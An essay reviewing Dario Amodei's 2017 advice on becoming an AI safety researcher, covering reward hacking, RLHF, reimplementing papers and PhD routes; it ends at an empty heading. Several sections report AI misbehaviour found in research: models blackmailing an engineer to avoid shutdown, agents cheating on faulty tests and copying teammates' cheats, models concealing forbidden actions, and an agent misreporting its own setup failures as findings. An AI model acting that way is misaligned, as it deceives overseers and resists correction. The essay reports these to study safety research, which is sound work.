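# Dario Amodei's 2017 advice on becoming an AI safety researcher

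## The 2017 interview and its case for experimental safety research

In July 2017 Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, gave a long interview about AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the third episode of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Amodei spent the first half explaining why the subject mattered and much of the rest giving practical advice to people who wanted a job like his.

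When Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, OpenAI was an 18-month-old nonprofit in San Francisco with about 55 staff, funded by donations from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, and a third person was due to join in a few weeks. Amodei had trained as a physicist and started machine learning at 28 or 29. He had joined OpenAI a year before the interview, after working at Baidu and Google. He now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

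Machine learning (ML) means building systems that learn from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Amodei wanted people to approach safety through it, and his advice comes down to four steps:

1. Pick safety problems that experiments on today's ML systems can address.
2. Reimplement published models, both to learn the craft and to find out whether you enjoy it.
3. Get research experience through a PhD, an internship or a residency at a lab.
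4. Join a large lab with a safety team, such as OpenAI or DeepMind.

The episode's show notes call an ML PhD "the most natural way" in, but Amodei did not consider it essential. When Wiblin suggested that the key advice was to do the PhD, Amodei replied that there were ways around it, and he had already mentioned his co-author Chris Olah, who never went to college. However, Amodei saw no reason for a young student who wants to do ML to take a PhD in some other field.

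The other three steps depend on the first. If researchers can learn nothing about the safety of later systems from experiments on current ones, an aspiring safety researcher has much less reason to train this way.

### Five problems and a boat race

Amodei had followed the AI safety community for some time and was unhappy with how abstractly its members discussed utility functions and incentives. He could not see what anyone was supposed to do next. Mainstream ML researchers, meanwhile, mostly thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their makers.

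A year before the interview he and five others had written a paper with both groups in mind. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from a badly chosen goal, a careless learning process or some other mistake in building the system. They left superintelligent machines out on purpose, because they thought such scenarios unnecessary and liable to produce speculation without precision. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

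- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for an office free of visible mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check every decision, so the robot must work out from a few answers that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
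- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Several of these matter most in reinforcement learning (RL), in which designers train a system to collect as much reward as it can by acting in an environment. Amodei explained reward hacking to Wiblin with a case from his own work, a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which he wrote with Jack Clark, describes the case in detail. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress round it, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other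 boats and went the wrong way round the track.

Amodei said that circling the lagoon was the correct solution to the problem the game had set. He was bothered by how hard such behaviour is to predict. A small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and a person can find a reward function perfectly clear and still have no idea what an agent will do with it. Anthropic has since used the same boat example to introduce the problem in language models.

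### The argument for studying weak systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Amodei preferred the term to "superintelligence" because nobody knows whether machines will quickly surpass the human level. His argument begins with the fact that nobody could build an AGI in 2017, so nobody could experiment on one.

That left reasoning, which he did not trust by itself. He told Wiblin that people who follow a long chain of argument without checking it against reality can very easily fool themselves, and he was suspicious of any research that lacked an empirical feedback loop.

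Amodei's solution was to look for problems that weak and strong systems would share, and to study them in weak systems, where researchers can test their ideas by experiment. One example is distributional shift. A speech recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of American speech will do very well with American speakers but terribly with British or Indian ones, and it will give no sign that anything is wrong. An AGI that learned in a simulation and then had to act in the real world would face the same sort of gap, with more at stake. A researcher who finds out how to make the recogniser fail gracefully can update the technique as systems improve. Amodei compared this with RL, where the same framework covers tasks from walking across a grid to playing Go.

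That month he also told the blogger jefftk (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017) that the most valuable safety research helps with present-day problems too, and that people can work on it in the same way as any other area of ML.

Amodei said that powerful systems almost certainly have problems of their own, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify those in advance. He acknowledged that his team's output might turn out to be "mostly just ML work", with no bearing on the systems that people finally build. He was content with that risk because he would lose little by doing ordinary ML research if useful safety work was not yet possible, and the field would gain a head start if it was. This was consistent with his view that the way to make AGI safe would, perhaps more likely than not, become clear as AGI came closer.

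This is a good bet if the worst outcome is wasted effort. Whether such work also speeds up AI is a separate dispute. But the work could also harm safety in a way Amodei did not discuss, since a method that works on weak systems may lead people to trust strong systems on which it does not work.

### Learning from human preferences

Amodei's example of the approach was a paper he co-wrote, which had come out a few weeks before the interview. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tackled reward hacking by doing without a hand-written reward.

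In their method, a human watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict the human's choices. The agent then uses RL to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

The reward model gives each step of a clip a score. If the scores add up to $R_1$ for one clip and $R_2$ for the other, the predicted probability that the human prefers clip 1 is

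$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two clips have equal total scores, the model predicts a 50 percent chance that the human will prefer either one, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73 percent for the higher-scoring clip. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the human's choices. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The researchers also allowed a 10 percent chance that the human had answered at random. They trained three reward models so that they could ask the human about the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most.

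Wiblin wanted to know how much human effort all this took. Amodei's figures ran low.

| | Amodei in the interview | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons, Atari game | a few thousand | 5,500 |
| Timesteps of play, Atari game | about 10 million | 50 million |
| Human comparisons, backflip | a few hundred | 900 |
| Human time, backflip | about 30 minutes | under an hour |

The differences do not affect his point that a person needs to look at only a small fraction of what the agent does. He put the fraction at less than 1 percent, or a tenth of a percent. The preprint of Christiano et al. (2017) gives less than 1 percent, and the conference abstract gives about 0.1 percent. As a rough check, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips in the Atari experiments cover 275,000 timesteps, or about half a percent of 50 million. As for the half hour, DeepMind (2017), whose researchers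 also worked on the project, gave 30 minutes as the low end too.

The method worked well on simulated robots, where 700 comparisons were enough for agents to perform nearly as well as those given the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard RL algorithm because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. The backflip was the most persuasive result. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip than human feedback did.

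Reward hacking still occurred, now through errors in the learned reward model or in human judgment. When the researchers gathered all their comparisons at the start and trained the agent against a reward model that no longer learned, one Pong player avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. In another experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be holding it. OpenAI's team added lines to the image to make depth easier to judge. Amodei told Wiblin that the method was a bit of progress on one safety problem, which seems about right.

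Other researchers soon built similar test beds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned problems such as side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration into small games. Two standard RL agents learned to maximise the visible reward quite well but failed wherever it left out something the designers cared about. These failures were unsurprising because neither agent had a way to notice the omission, but researchers could now use the games to measure how well a remedy worked.

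### The objection from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) approached AI safety through mathematics and formal logic. Amodei told Wiblin that people there thought catastrophe was the default outcome, or that avoiding it meant solving an incredibly hard maths problem. He said he generally agreed with neither view.

The quarrel predated the interview. In October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoc in biophysics at Stanford, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI to argue about the institute's strategy. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, joined him. According to the transcript, Karnofsky opened by saying that he had a lot of conversations with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy was.

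MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements, and every participant had approved the text. Yudkowsky held that a safe AI would have to rest on lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent utility function, meaning a goal that people can inspect. He did not think statistics on a system's good behaviour so far would be enough. He gave the example of an AI that optimises for the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness, and ends by tiling the universe with smiling faces. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test. The fault would show only once it had the power to make smiles some other way.

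Karnofsky thought many of the hard problems could wait until researchers had better tools. Yudkowsky replied that development might move too fast to leave time to solve them later. He also expected that MIRI would have to get a problem 50 or 80 percent solved and state it precisely before handing it to academics, whereas Amodei and Steinhardt thought a description in English would be enough.

Amodei and Steinhardt found the smiling-faces kind of failure implausible. Three years later, Amodei was writing about a smaller failure of a similar kind, in which a boat circled a lagoon because its designers had chosen a proxy for the goal and the system maximised the proxy. This gives Yudkowsky limited support, because the fault appeared during ordinary training in a video game, where it did no harm and its designers learned from it. Amodei's approach depends on faults of that sort, whereas Yudkowsky's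 argument requires a fault that stays hidden until the system is powerful.

MIRI had earlier heard the framing used in *Concrete Problems* and hesitated over it. MIRI (2014) released notes of a conversation in which Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser to motivate AI safety with bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted a piece along those lines, but some people were not excited by it.

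### The premise against later evidence

Amodei bet that something learned on toy systems would carry over to far more capable ones, and in at least one case it plainly did. In 2020 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, again including Amodei and Christiano, published *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which applied the method used on video games to language models. People compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was trained to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The technique, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of training chatbots.

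Then people began to use the models for more than chat. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer, in a fictional scenario, to avoid being shut down. They attributed this mainly to gaps in the safety training. The vast majority of the training data was ordinary chat-based RLHF data, which was enough when people mainly talked to the models but not when the models acted through software tools. The safety training had run into distributional shift, one of the problems on the 2016 list.

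Training on scenarios that resembled the test cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked equally well on the test and better on a broader audit that looked nothing like the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmails in the test scenario, but it misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

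Amodei's side can fairly point out that experiments found both this fault and the better repair. But a team that had stopped at the good test score would have been badly misled, which fits Yudkowsky's remark about behaviour that merely seems nice.

Fixes for faults that a benchmark can measure do seem to carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Still, a 4.7-fold increase in size is modest compared with the gap between an Atari-playing system and an AGI, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately avoided problems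 where human judges cannot reliably tell whether a fix has worked.

Reward hacking still occurs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which cites *Concrete Problems* for the definition, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could honestly submit correct code and fail that test, or report it. Some cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw one went on to cheat.

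These findings have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a single bad test, and the models differed enormously. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Even so, a concept that Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot still describes the misbehaviour of frontier models ten years later, much as he hoped it would. But most of the agents would have seemed fairly honest if tested one at a time. The contagion appeared only when they worked in groups, and finding it took a new kind of experiment.

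Yudkowsky's view has proved more accurate on another of the 2013 disagreements. Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI, while Yudkowsky expected such systems to be opaque at first and to become partly transparent only later. By 2017, Amodei was calling the transparency of neural networks an urgent problem and saying he did not know how anyone would use an understanding of their parts to correct bad behaviour.

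Experimental safety research remains urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has moved from trying to understand networks completely towards work that should help safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues (2025) report a similar move at Google DeepMind, which also decided to measure progress by empirical feedback. So Amodei's taste in research has spread. But part of the reason for Anthropic's shift is that the usual feedback may be getting worse. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading what they write catches less. Lindsey also mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions.

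None of this settles MIRI's central claim, because experiments on weaker systems would miss faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough. The mathematics has not been worked out either, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes the institute's turn towards policy and public outreach. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

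## Reimplementing published papers as training and as a test of fit

Amodei gave beginners one exercise for learning to run experiments. He recommended it several times in the interview, both to a 17-year-old and to a 25-year-old economics graduate. The beginner picks a recent machine learning paper, writes their own code for the model it describes, and tries to match the published results. They then change something to see if they can improve the model, and go on to the next paper. Amodei wanted people to get through as many models as possible, as quickly as possible.

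Amodei told Wiblin that people could reimplement papers at home while still in high school. They would need the programming language Python, Google's free TensorFlow software for building neural networks, and a roughly $1,000 graphics processor (GPU) to train them on. He had thought more than once about a grant programme to buy GPUs for interested 17-year-olds.

For reinforcement learning he suggested two starting points:

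- DQN, which DeepMind published in 2013, trains a network to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A3C runs many copies of an agent in parallel, and all of them update one shared network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely.

A beginner who got stuck could take someone else's DQN code and try to improve it.

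Amodei said that reimplementing published papers teaches a knack that comes with hands-on practice, although he acknowledged that a beginner would miss some of what researchers tell each other but find hard to put in a paper. He also said that the exercise predicts how well someone will do in graduate school and in the test that OpenAI gave to applicants. Finally, he thought it shows whether a person likes the work, since he expected implementing models to fill more than half of a researcher's job. He said that people who found it painful would not enjoy any kind of AI research, and that those who found it addictive might have found their career.

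Amodei gave no figures for these claims. The one about OpenAI's test is easy to believe, since the test presumably involved much the same task. Whether the other two are true depends on what researchers spend their time doing and how much of it a person can learn by copying finished work.

### Eight months on one paper

Rahtz (2018) chose to reproduce a paper that Amodei had just co-written, on training agents from people's choices between video clips. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz cites "a few recommendations" that reproducing papers improves machine learning skills, but does not mention Amodei by name.

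Rahtz expected the project to take three months of his spare time, which he considered pessimistic, but it took about eight. Other parts of his life caused some of the delay, but he spent most of his hours on the project debugging. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple test environment took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

The worst bug took a couple of months to find. Neural networks often learn badly from data on an awkward scale, so programmers normalise it, which means rescaling it to a standard range. Rahtz's program used the game's screen images to train both the agent and the reward model, but he had forgotten to normalise them for the reward model. He had also made a mistake in normalising the rewards. The obvious check didn't reveal the problem, because the reward model was predicting the choices between clips perfectly well.

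He got his first real clue when training went much better on the difference between successive frames than on the frames themselves. He was tempted to keep the change and move on, but he could not see why it should matter so much in such a simple game. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the static background, so he suspected that the scale of the raw pixel values was the problem.

While tidying up the code at the end, he found a stranger bug. He had implemented part of the reward model wrongly, but when he corrected it, training stopped working, even though the reward model's predictions were as accurate as before.

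He then found that he could not trust his successes either. He took a run that had worked, in which the agent only had to move a dot to the centre of a square, and repeated it three times with the same settings, but only one of the repeats succeeded. RL agents start with random numbers and explore partly at random, so the same program can learn in one run and fail in the next.

This makes debugging very slow. Suppose a correct program succeeds in a third of its runs. Someone who tries it once will wrongly conclude two times out of three that it is broken. Even three runs will all fail with probability

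$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{8}{27} \approx 30\%$$

A run of the game Pong took about ten hours, and the three runs Rahtz used to test each idea cost about $15. He spent about $850 in total on rented computers and also used his university's machines for free. Amodei's figure of $1,000 was about the right order of magnitude, but money was the smaller part of what the project required.

The long runs changed how Rahtz worked. In ordinary programming he would test the first explanation that came to mind, because the test took seconds. When he had to wait overnight for each result, he could work this way for a week and learn almost nothing. He began to spend half an hour or more listing possible explanations before he started a run, and he kept a detailed log of what he hoped to learn from each one.

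The project eventually succeeded. His agents learned to play Pong and to drive alongside other cars in Enduro, even though he left out several features of the original method, including using three reward models to choose which clips to ask about.

He thought his engineering had improved a lot, but his research ability, which he had wanted to improve, had hardly changed. He had come to think that the harder part of research was finding ideas that are both interesting and concrete enough to carry out. Reading influential papers and writing critical analyses of them might have taught him more about finding such ideas. He suggested that people who wanted both skills find a paper with clean code and try to extend it.

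Rahtz did not follow Amodei's recipe very closely. Amodei wanted people to implement many models quickly, whereas Rahtz spent eight months on a single paper with several parts that had to work together, and later advised others to avoid such papers. Extending a paper is also close to what Amodei meant by changing something once the implementation works. But Rahtz's complaint would probably still apply if the exercise were quicker, because someone who reimplements ten papers is still working on questions that other people chose.

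He may have understated what he learned, though. He refused to accept an improvement he could not explain, and that is a large part of doing experiments well.

### Leike's disagreement

Jan Leike, who co-authored the preferences paper and worked at DeepMind at the time, made a point similar to Rahtz's from an employer's perspective. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked him where he disagreed with Amodei. He agreed with almost everything, but he would have given a different answer on how to tell whether you are suited to research.

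Leike looked for people who find research fun and easy, get obsessed with puzzles, and think in their spare time about questions that perhaps nobody can answer. He also wanted them to be able to explain an idea clearly and concisely to someone new to it. He put less weight on implementing models because DeepMind had research engineers who were very good at it, which left the researchers more time for conceptual questions. He said researchers had to be able to code but did not necessarily code much. He spent his own days reading papers, sitting in meetings, planning what to work on next and talking to engineers about their progress.

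This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's estimate that implementation would fill more than half the job, unless each man was describing the work at his own lab. They were also describing different jobs. Amodei's exercise is a good sample of the work of a research engineer, who mainly builds and runs experiments. Leike's signs bear more directly on the work of a research scientist, who mainly chooses the questions and leads the projects. Leike made the same distinction when he advised people who knew little machine learning. He said those drawn to implementation could work through online tutorials and build models, while those drawn to research should try a real project with a supervisor or on an internship and see how it went.

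However, Amodei's test is easier to check than Leike's signs, because beginners can compare their results with the published ones. Almost everyone who wants to be a researcher believes that they love puzzles, and nobody can easily check alone whether their own ideas are any good. An aspiring research scientist could reasonably use both, treating failure at Amodei's exercise as a warning and success as a reason to try some research.

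### AI systems that reimplement papers

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, and it has become much better at reimplementing papers. *PaperBench* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark, gave AI agents 20 machine learning papers and asked them to write the code from scratch. The researchers ran each agent's code to see whether it reproduced the results, and a language model graded the work against a marking scheme that the paper's authors had approved.

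| | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI agent | all 20 papers | 21.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 model | three papers | 26.6% |
| People with or studying for ML PhDs, 48 hours, best of three attempts | the same three papers | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's o1 model | easier version that grades only the code | 43.4% |

Trained people who spent 48 hours reimplementing a paper got less than half the marks, so a beginner's failure to match a recent paper in a weekend is weak evidence about their talent.

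Those AI scores are now very old by the field's standards. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard has Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, at 63.5 percent. The leaderboard doesn't list which version of the test the model took, so some of the rise from 21 percent may not be real. Kimi K2.5 is also not among today's strongest models.

Replica, a newer set of tasks, requires evidence that the experiments were actually run. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes its 310 tasks, which are based on 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. Each task hides a plot from the paper, and the AI must recreate it by running the experiments the paper describes. The researchers also built a smaller model, Faraday, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and had it direct a model with an estimated 5 trillion. The pair did meaningfully better than the large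 model alone. So even among AI systems, directing a replication seems to be partly a separate skill from writing its code.

People who build software with these models have noticed the change too. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Two years earlier, the AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed in *Automation of AI R&D* had expected AI to take over engineering tasks more easily than generating ideas.

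### A hiring test that Claude could pass

Amodei recommended reimplementing papers partly as preparation for OpenAI's hiring test. Anthropic, which he now runs, has had trouble keeping one of its own hiring tests too hard for its models.

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test for performance engineers, who make Anthropic's programs run faster on its chips. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and they could use AI tools. Over 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. The test seems to have worked well at first. One early candidate scored far above everyone else and, soon after starting work, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little on their résumés to recommend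 them.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume found the point where it began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and cut the time limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark of the new version in under an hour. By the end of the second hour, it had matched the best human score within the time limit, set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

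Hume did not want to ban AI, since people would use it on the job. He also rejected asking candidates to beat Claude's score by a wide margin, because people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and he feared that their best strategy would be to sit back and watch. A harder problem based on his own past work also failed, because Claude solved it when given longer to think.

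He ended up with a set of odd programming puzzles that use a tiny, restrictive instruction set, unlike anything the engineers do at work. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work, but he regretted the loss of realism and wondered how long the puzzles would last. Anthropic has released considerably stronger models since then, so the puzzles may already be obsolete, like the earlier versions.

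The test measured a specialised kind of engineering, and a research test might hold up better or worse. The difficulty still applies to Amodei's second claim. A finished reimplementation used to be decent evidence that its author could implement models, but an employer who receives one today learns very little unless the candidate can explain it.

People can still test themselves, because they know whether they had help. But a beginner who enjoys the exercise without AI has found that they like work the job may no longer involve. Hume reports that Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do, but more of it is designing systems, checking that they work correctly, simplifying Claude's code, and difficult debugging of the kind Rahtz would have recognised.

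### The judgement that remains

To find out how much of its own work AI can do, the research group Epoch AI graded models against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on those that called for judgement. For example, they could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

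One of their mistakes is close to the kind Rahtz learned to catch. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too small a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A researcher who had lost two months to a normalisation bug would probably have suspected the setup first.

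Fable 5.1 had trouble getting a point across. When Epoch asked it to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, it crammed in so much information that the graph was hard to follow. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Leike named clear explanation as one of the qualities he looked for in a researcher, and turning a promising idea into a workable experiment is close to what Rahtz felt he had not learned from reimplementing a paper. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard.

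The gap may not last. By October, Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the human standard on more tasks as it improves.

For now there is a reasonable case that reimplementation still builds judgement. In Hume's account, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped partway through the second version of the test, where most humans also stop, because it had concluded that it had reached the limit of the chip's memory. Hume knew the problem well enough to see that a better score was possible. When he told Claude that score, it reasoned further and found the trick. Someone who has never made a model work will find it harder to tell whether an AI's disappointing result is a real finding or comes from a bug in the code.

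This doesn't mean beginners should write every line themselves. If an AI had found the normalisation bug in an afternoon, Rahtz would have had months to try his own ideas, which is the practice he felt he had missed. But he might also never have seen the puzzling improvement that taught him to be suspicious.

A sensible compromise is to build one or two small models by hand and then use AI to reproduce and extend more ambitious papers, while keeping the habits Rahtz learned the slow way. Before each run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If he wouldn't be very surprised, he imagined that it had failed, worked out the most likely reason and fixed that first.

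## PhDs, residencies and other routes to a first research job

For someone who had built a few models at home and enjoyed it, Amodei's advice on finding an employer depended on their starting point.

| Starting point | Amodei's advice |
|---|---|
| Student who wants to do ML | An ML PhD with the best people available |
| PhD in another field | Learn ML directly, then an internship or residency, but no second PhD |
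| A year or two into an ML PhD | An internship at a lab, which may lead to a job before the PhD ends |
| Early career, or another background | Implement models, then try the Google Brain Residency |
| No degree | Possible, with more to prove |

The Brain Residency let people spend a year at Google studying ML alongside its researchers. Amodei told Wiblin that several residents had since applied to OpenAI or elsewhere. He liked internships and residencies partly because people learn a little more at each step about whether the career suits them.

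Amodei advised against a second PhD because employers cared little about the subject of the first. Google wanted a doctorate for some positions but would accept any field, and OpenAI didn't much mind whether applicants had one. Amodei's own PhD was in physics. He had studied the brain hoping to understand intelligence. By the end of a short postdoc, AI was starting to work, so he decided he might learn more by building parts of an intelligence himself. His colleagues came from neuroscience and mathematics as well as physics.

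Amodei said that Olah went straight to Google without a degree. He warned that people without the usual credentials have to show more technical ability than everyone else. Olah's career shows that this route is possible, but a school-leaver can infer very little from it about the odds of success.

For most students, a PhD offered an advantage in hiring as well as training. OpenAI hired heavily from PhD programmes because its researchers knew many of the professors, and Amodei was keen to interview students who had led impressive papers. He named Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal as the usual places.

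This advice reflected Amodei's view that plenty of people were interested in safety and that very strong ML talent was "the limiting factor". He wanted people with both an extremely strong ML background and a deep interest in safety, and OpenAI did not lower its ML standard for people who wanted to work on safety. He had also noticed that people who understood ML deeply tended to grasp the safety problems better once they thought about them. So a keen beginner should put most of their effort into ML.

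### Leike on degrees and supervisors

Wiblin introduced his March 2018 interview with Jan Leike as partly a response to Amodei's. Leike also favoured an ML PhD and was much more specific about how to get one.

He told Wiblin and Harris that the perfect undergraduate degree was computer science and mathematics, though physics or another quantitative subject would do. Students should generally take harder courses over easier ones, and maths courses over applied ones, even if the maths seemed irrelevant to their plans. They should try to publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD, to show that they can do research. They should look for a supervisor who supervises well and has time for them, which often rules out the most famous professors. Before going to a conference, they should read the interesting papers so they could ask the researchers questions that others hadn't asked.

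Leike valued the PhD as a way to learn research skills that online courses don't teach. For the same reason, he worried about people who set out early to do AI safety research independently. In his experience, they tended not to be very successful. He saw people hurry into safety before they had the skills, and suggested switching to it late in a PhD or afterwards. He gave no figures, and someone hiring for DeepMind would not necessarily hear about the independent researchers who did well. But most beginners would struggle to learn research with nobody to correct them.

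Leike estimated that an ML PhD took five or six years in the US, or three to four in Europe after a master's degree. Places were also hard to get, because many senior researchers had left for industry just as many more people began applying. Amodei had switched to ML before most of those applicants.

Leike also described the shortage a little differently, saying that DeepMind could not find enough people who both had ML training and were excited about safety. Amodei's view implied teaching ML to people who already cared about safety, but Leike's implied that it would help just as much to interest trained ML researchers in safety.

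### Six weeks of preparation

Daniel Ziegler started an ML PhD at Stanford and went on leave after two weeks. Stanford had admitted him because of his undergraduate research, in which he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. That research had nothing to do with ML, and he realised he had a lot of catching up to do. He also had no safety research ideas of his own that he thought would make much difference. A health scare, which proved to be a false alarm, gave him another reason to stop and think.

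*PhD or programming* (Wiblin and Harris, November 2018) includes Ziegler's account and an interview with Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain. After a couple of months off, Ziegler applied to OpenAI and MIRI as an engineer. He and a housemate spent about six weeks preparing him for the OpenAI interview, using a list of about 50 key deep RL papers that Josh Achiam of OpenAI's safety team had compiled. Both organisations offered him a job, and he chose OpenAI.

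Olsson's guide to accompany the interview, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (80,000 Hours, 2018), explains what the six weeks involved. Ziegler and his housemate got through only 20 to 30 of the papers. They read each one separately for about an hour and a half, then discussed it for half an hour. More importantly, they implemented a handful of the main algorithms, including DQN, spending two to ten days on each. They began with very easy environments and moved on to Atari games. They settled for versions of some algorithms that more or less worked, but kept fixing bugs in one, PPO, until its performance came close to that of OpenAI's own version. Ziegler later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics.

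This looks a lot like Amodei's exercise because Amodei had suggested it. Ziegler talked to him before starting and planned the six weeks around his advice. Ziegler's hiring is evidence that the method works, but Amodei also led the team that hired him, so it is weaker evidence of how other employers would have judged the same preparation.

Wiblin contrasted the six weeks with the four to seven years that Ziegler might have spent on a PhD. The comparison is a bit unfair to the PhD, because Ziegler had already studied computer science at MIT and was good enough for Stanford to take a chance on him. He was also preparing to be a research engineer, a job in which he would build and test other people's ideas, whereas a PhD is meant to teach people to come up with their own.

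Olsson is more careful about who can do this. She wrote her guide for people who could already pass a software engineering interview at Google, and estimated that they would need at least 200 hours to learn to implement and debug ML algorithms. Ziegler's six weeks would come to 240 hours at 40 hours a week, which is close to that minimum, although he sometimes worked 12-hour days. She also told readers to email a study plan to the team they hoped to join, so that they wouldn't spend weeks on skills the team didn't need.

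Ryan Carey, who sometimes coached would-be safety researchers for 80,000 Hours, thought the route was realistic for many software engineers. Bye (2019) reports in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* that Carey considered the standard high, "but not insanely so", and thought someone with a couple of years as a Google engineer and an interest in AI had a fair chance of a research engineering job at a top lab. Bye checked the advice with Ziegler, who agreed and suggested roughly reimplementing several papers as well as replicating one in full.

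### Olsson's objection to "AI safety" as a career

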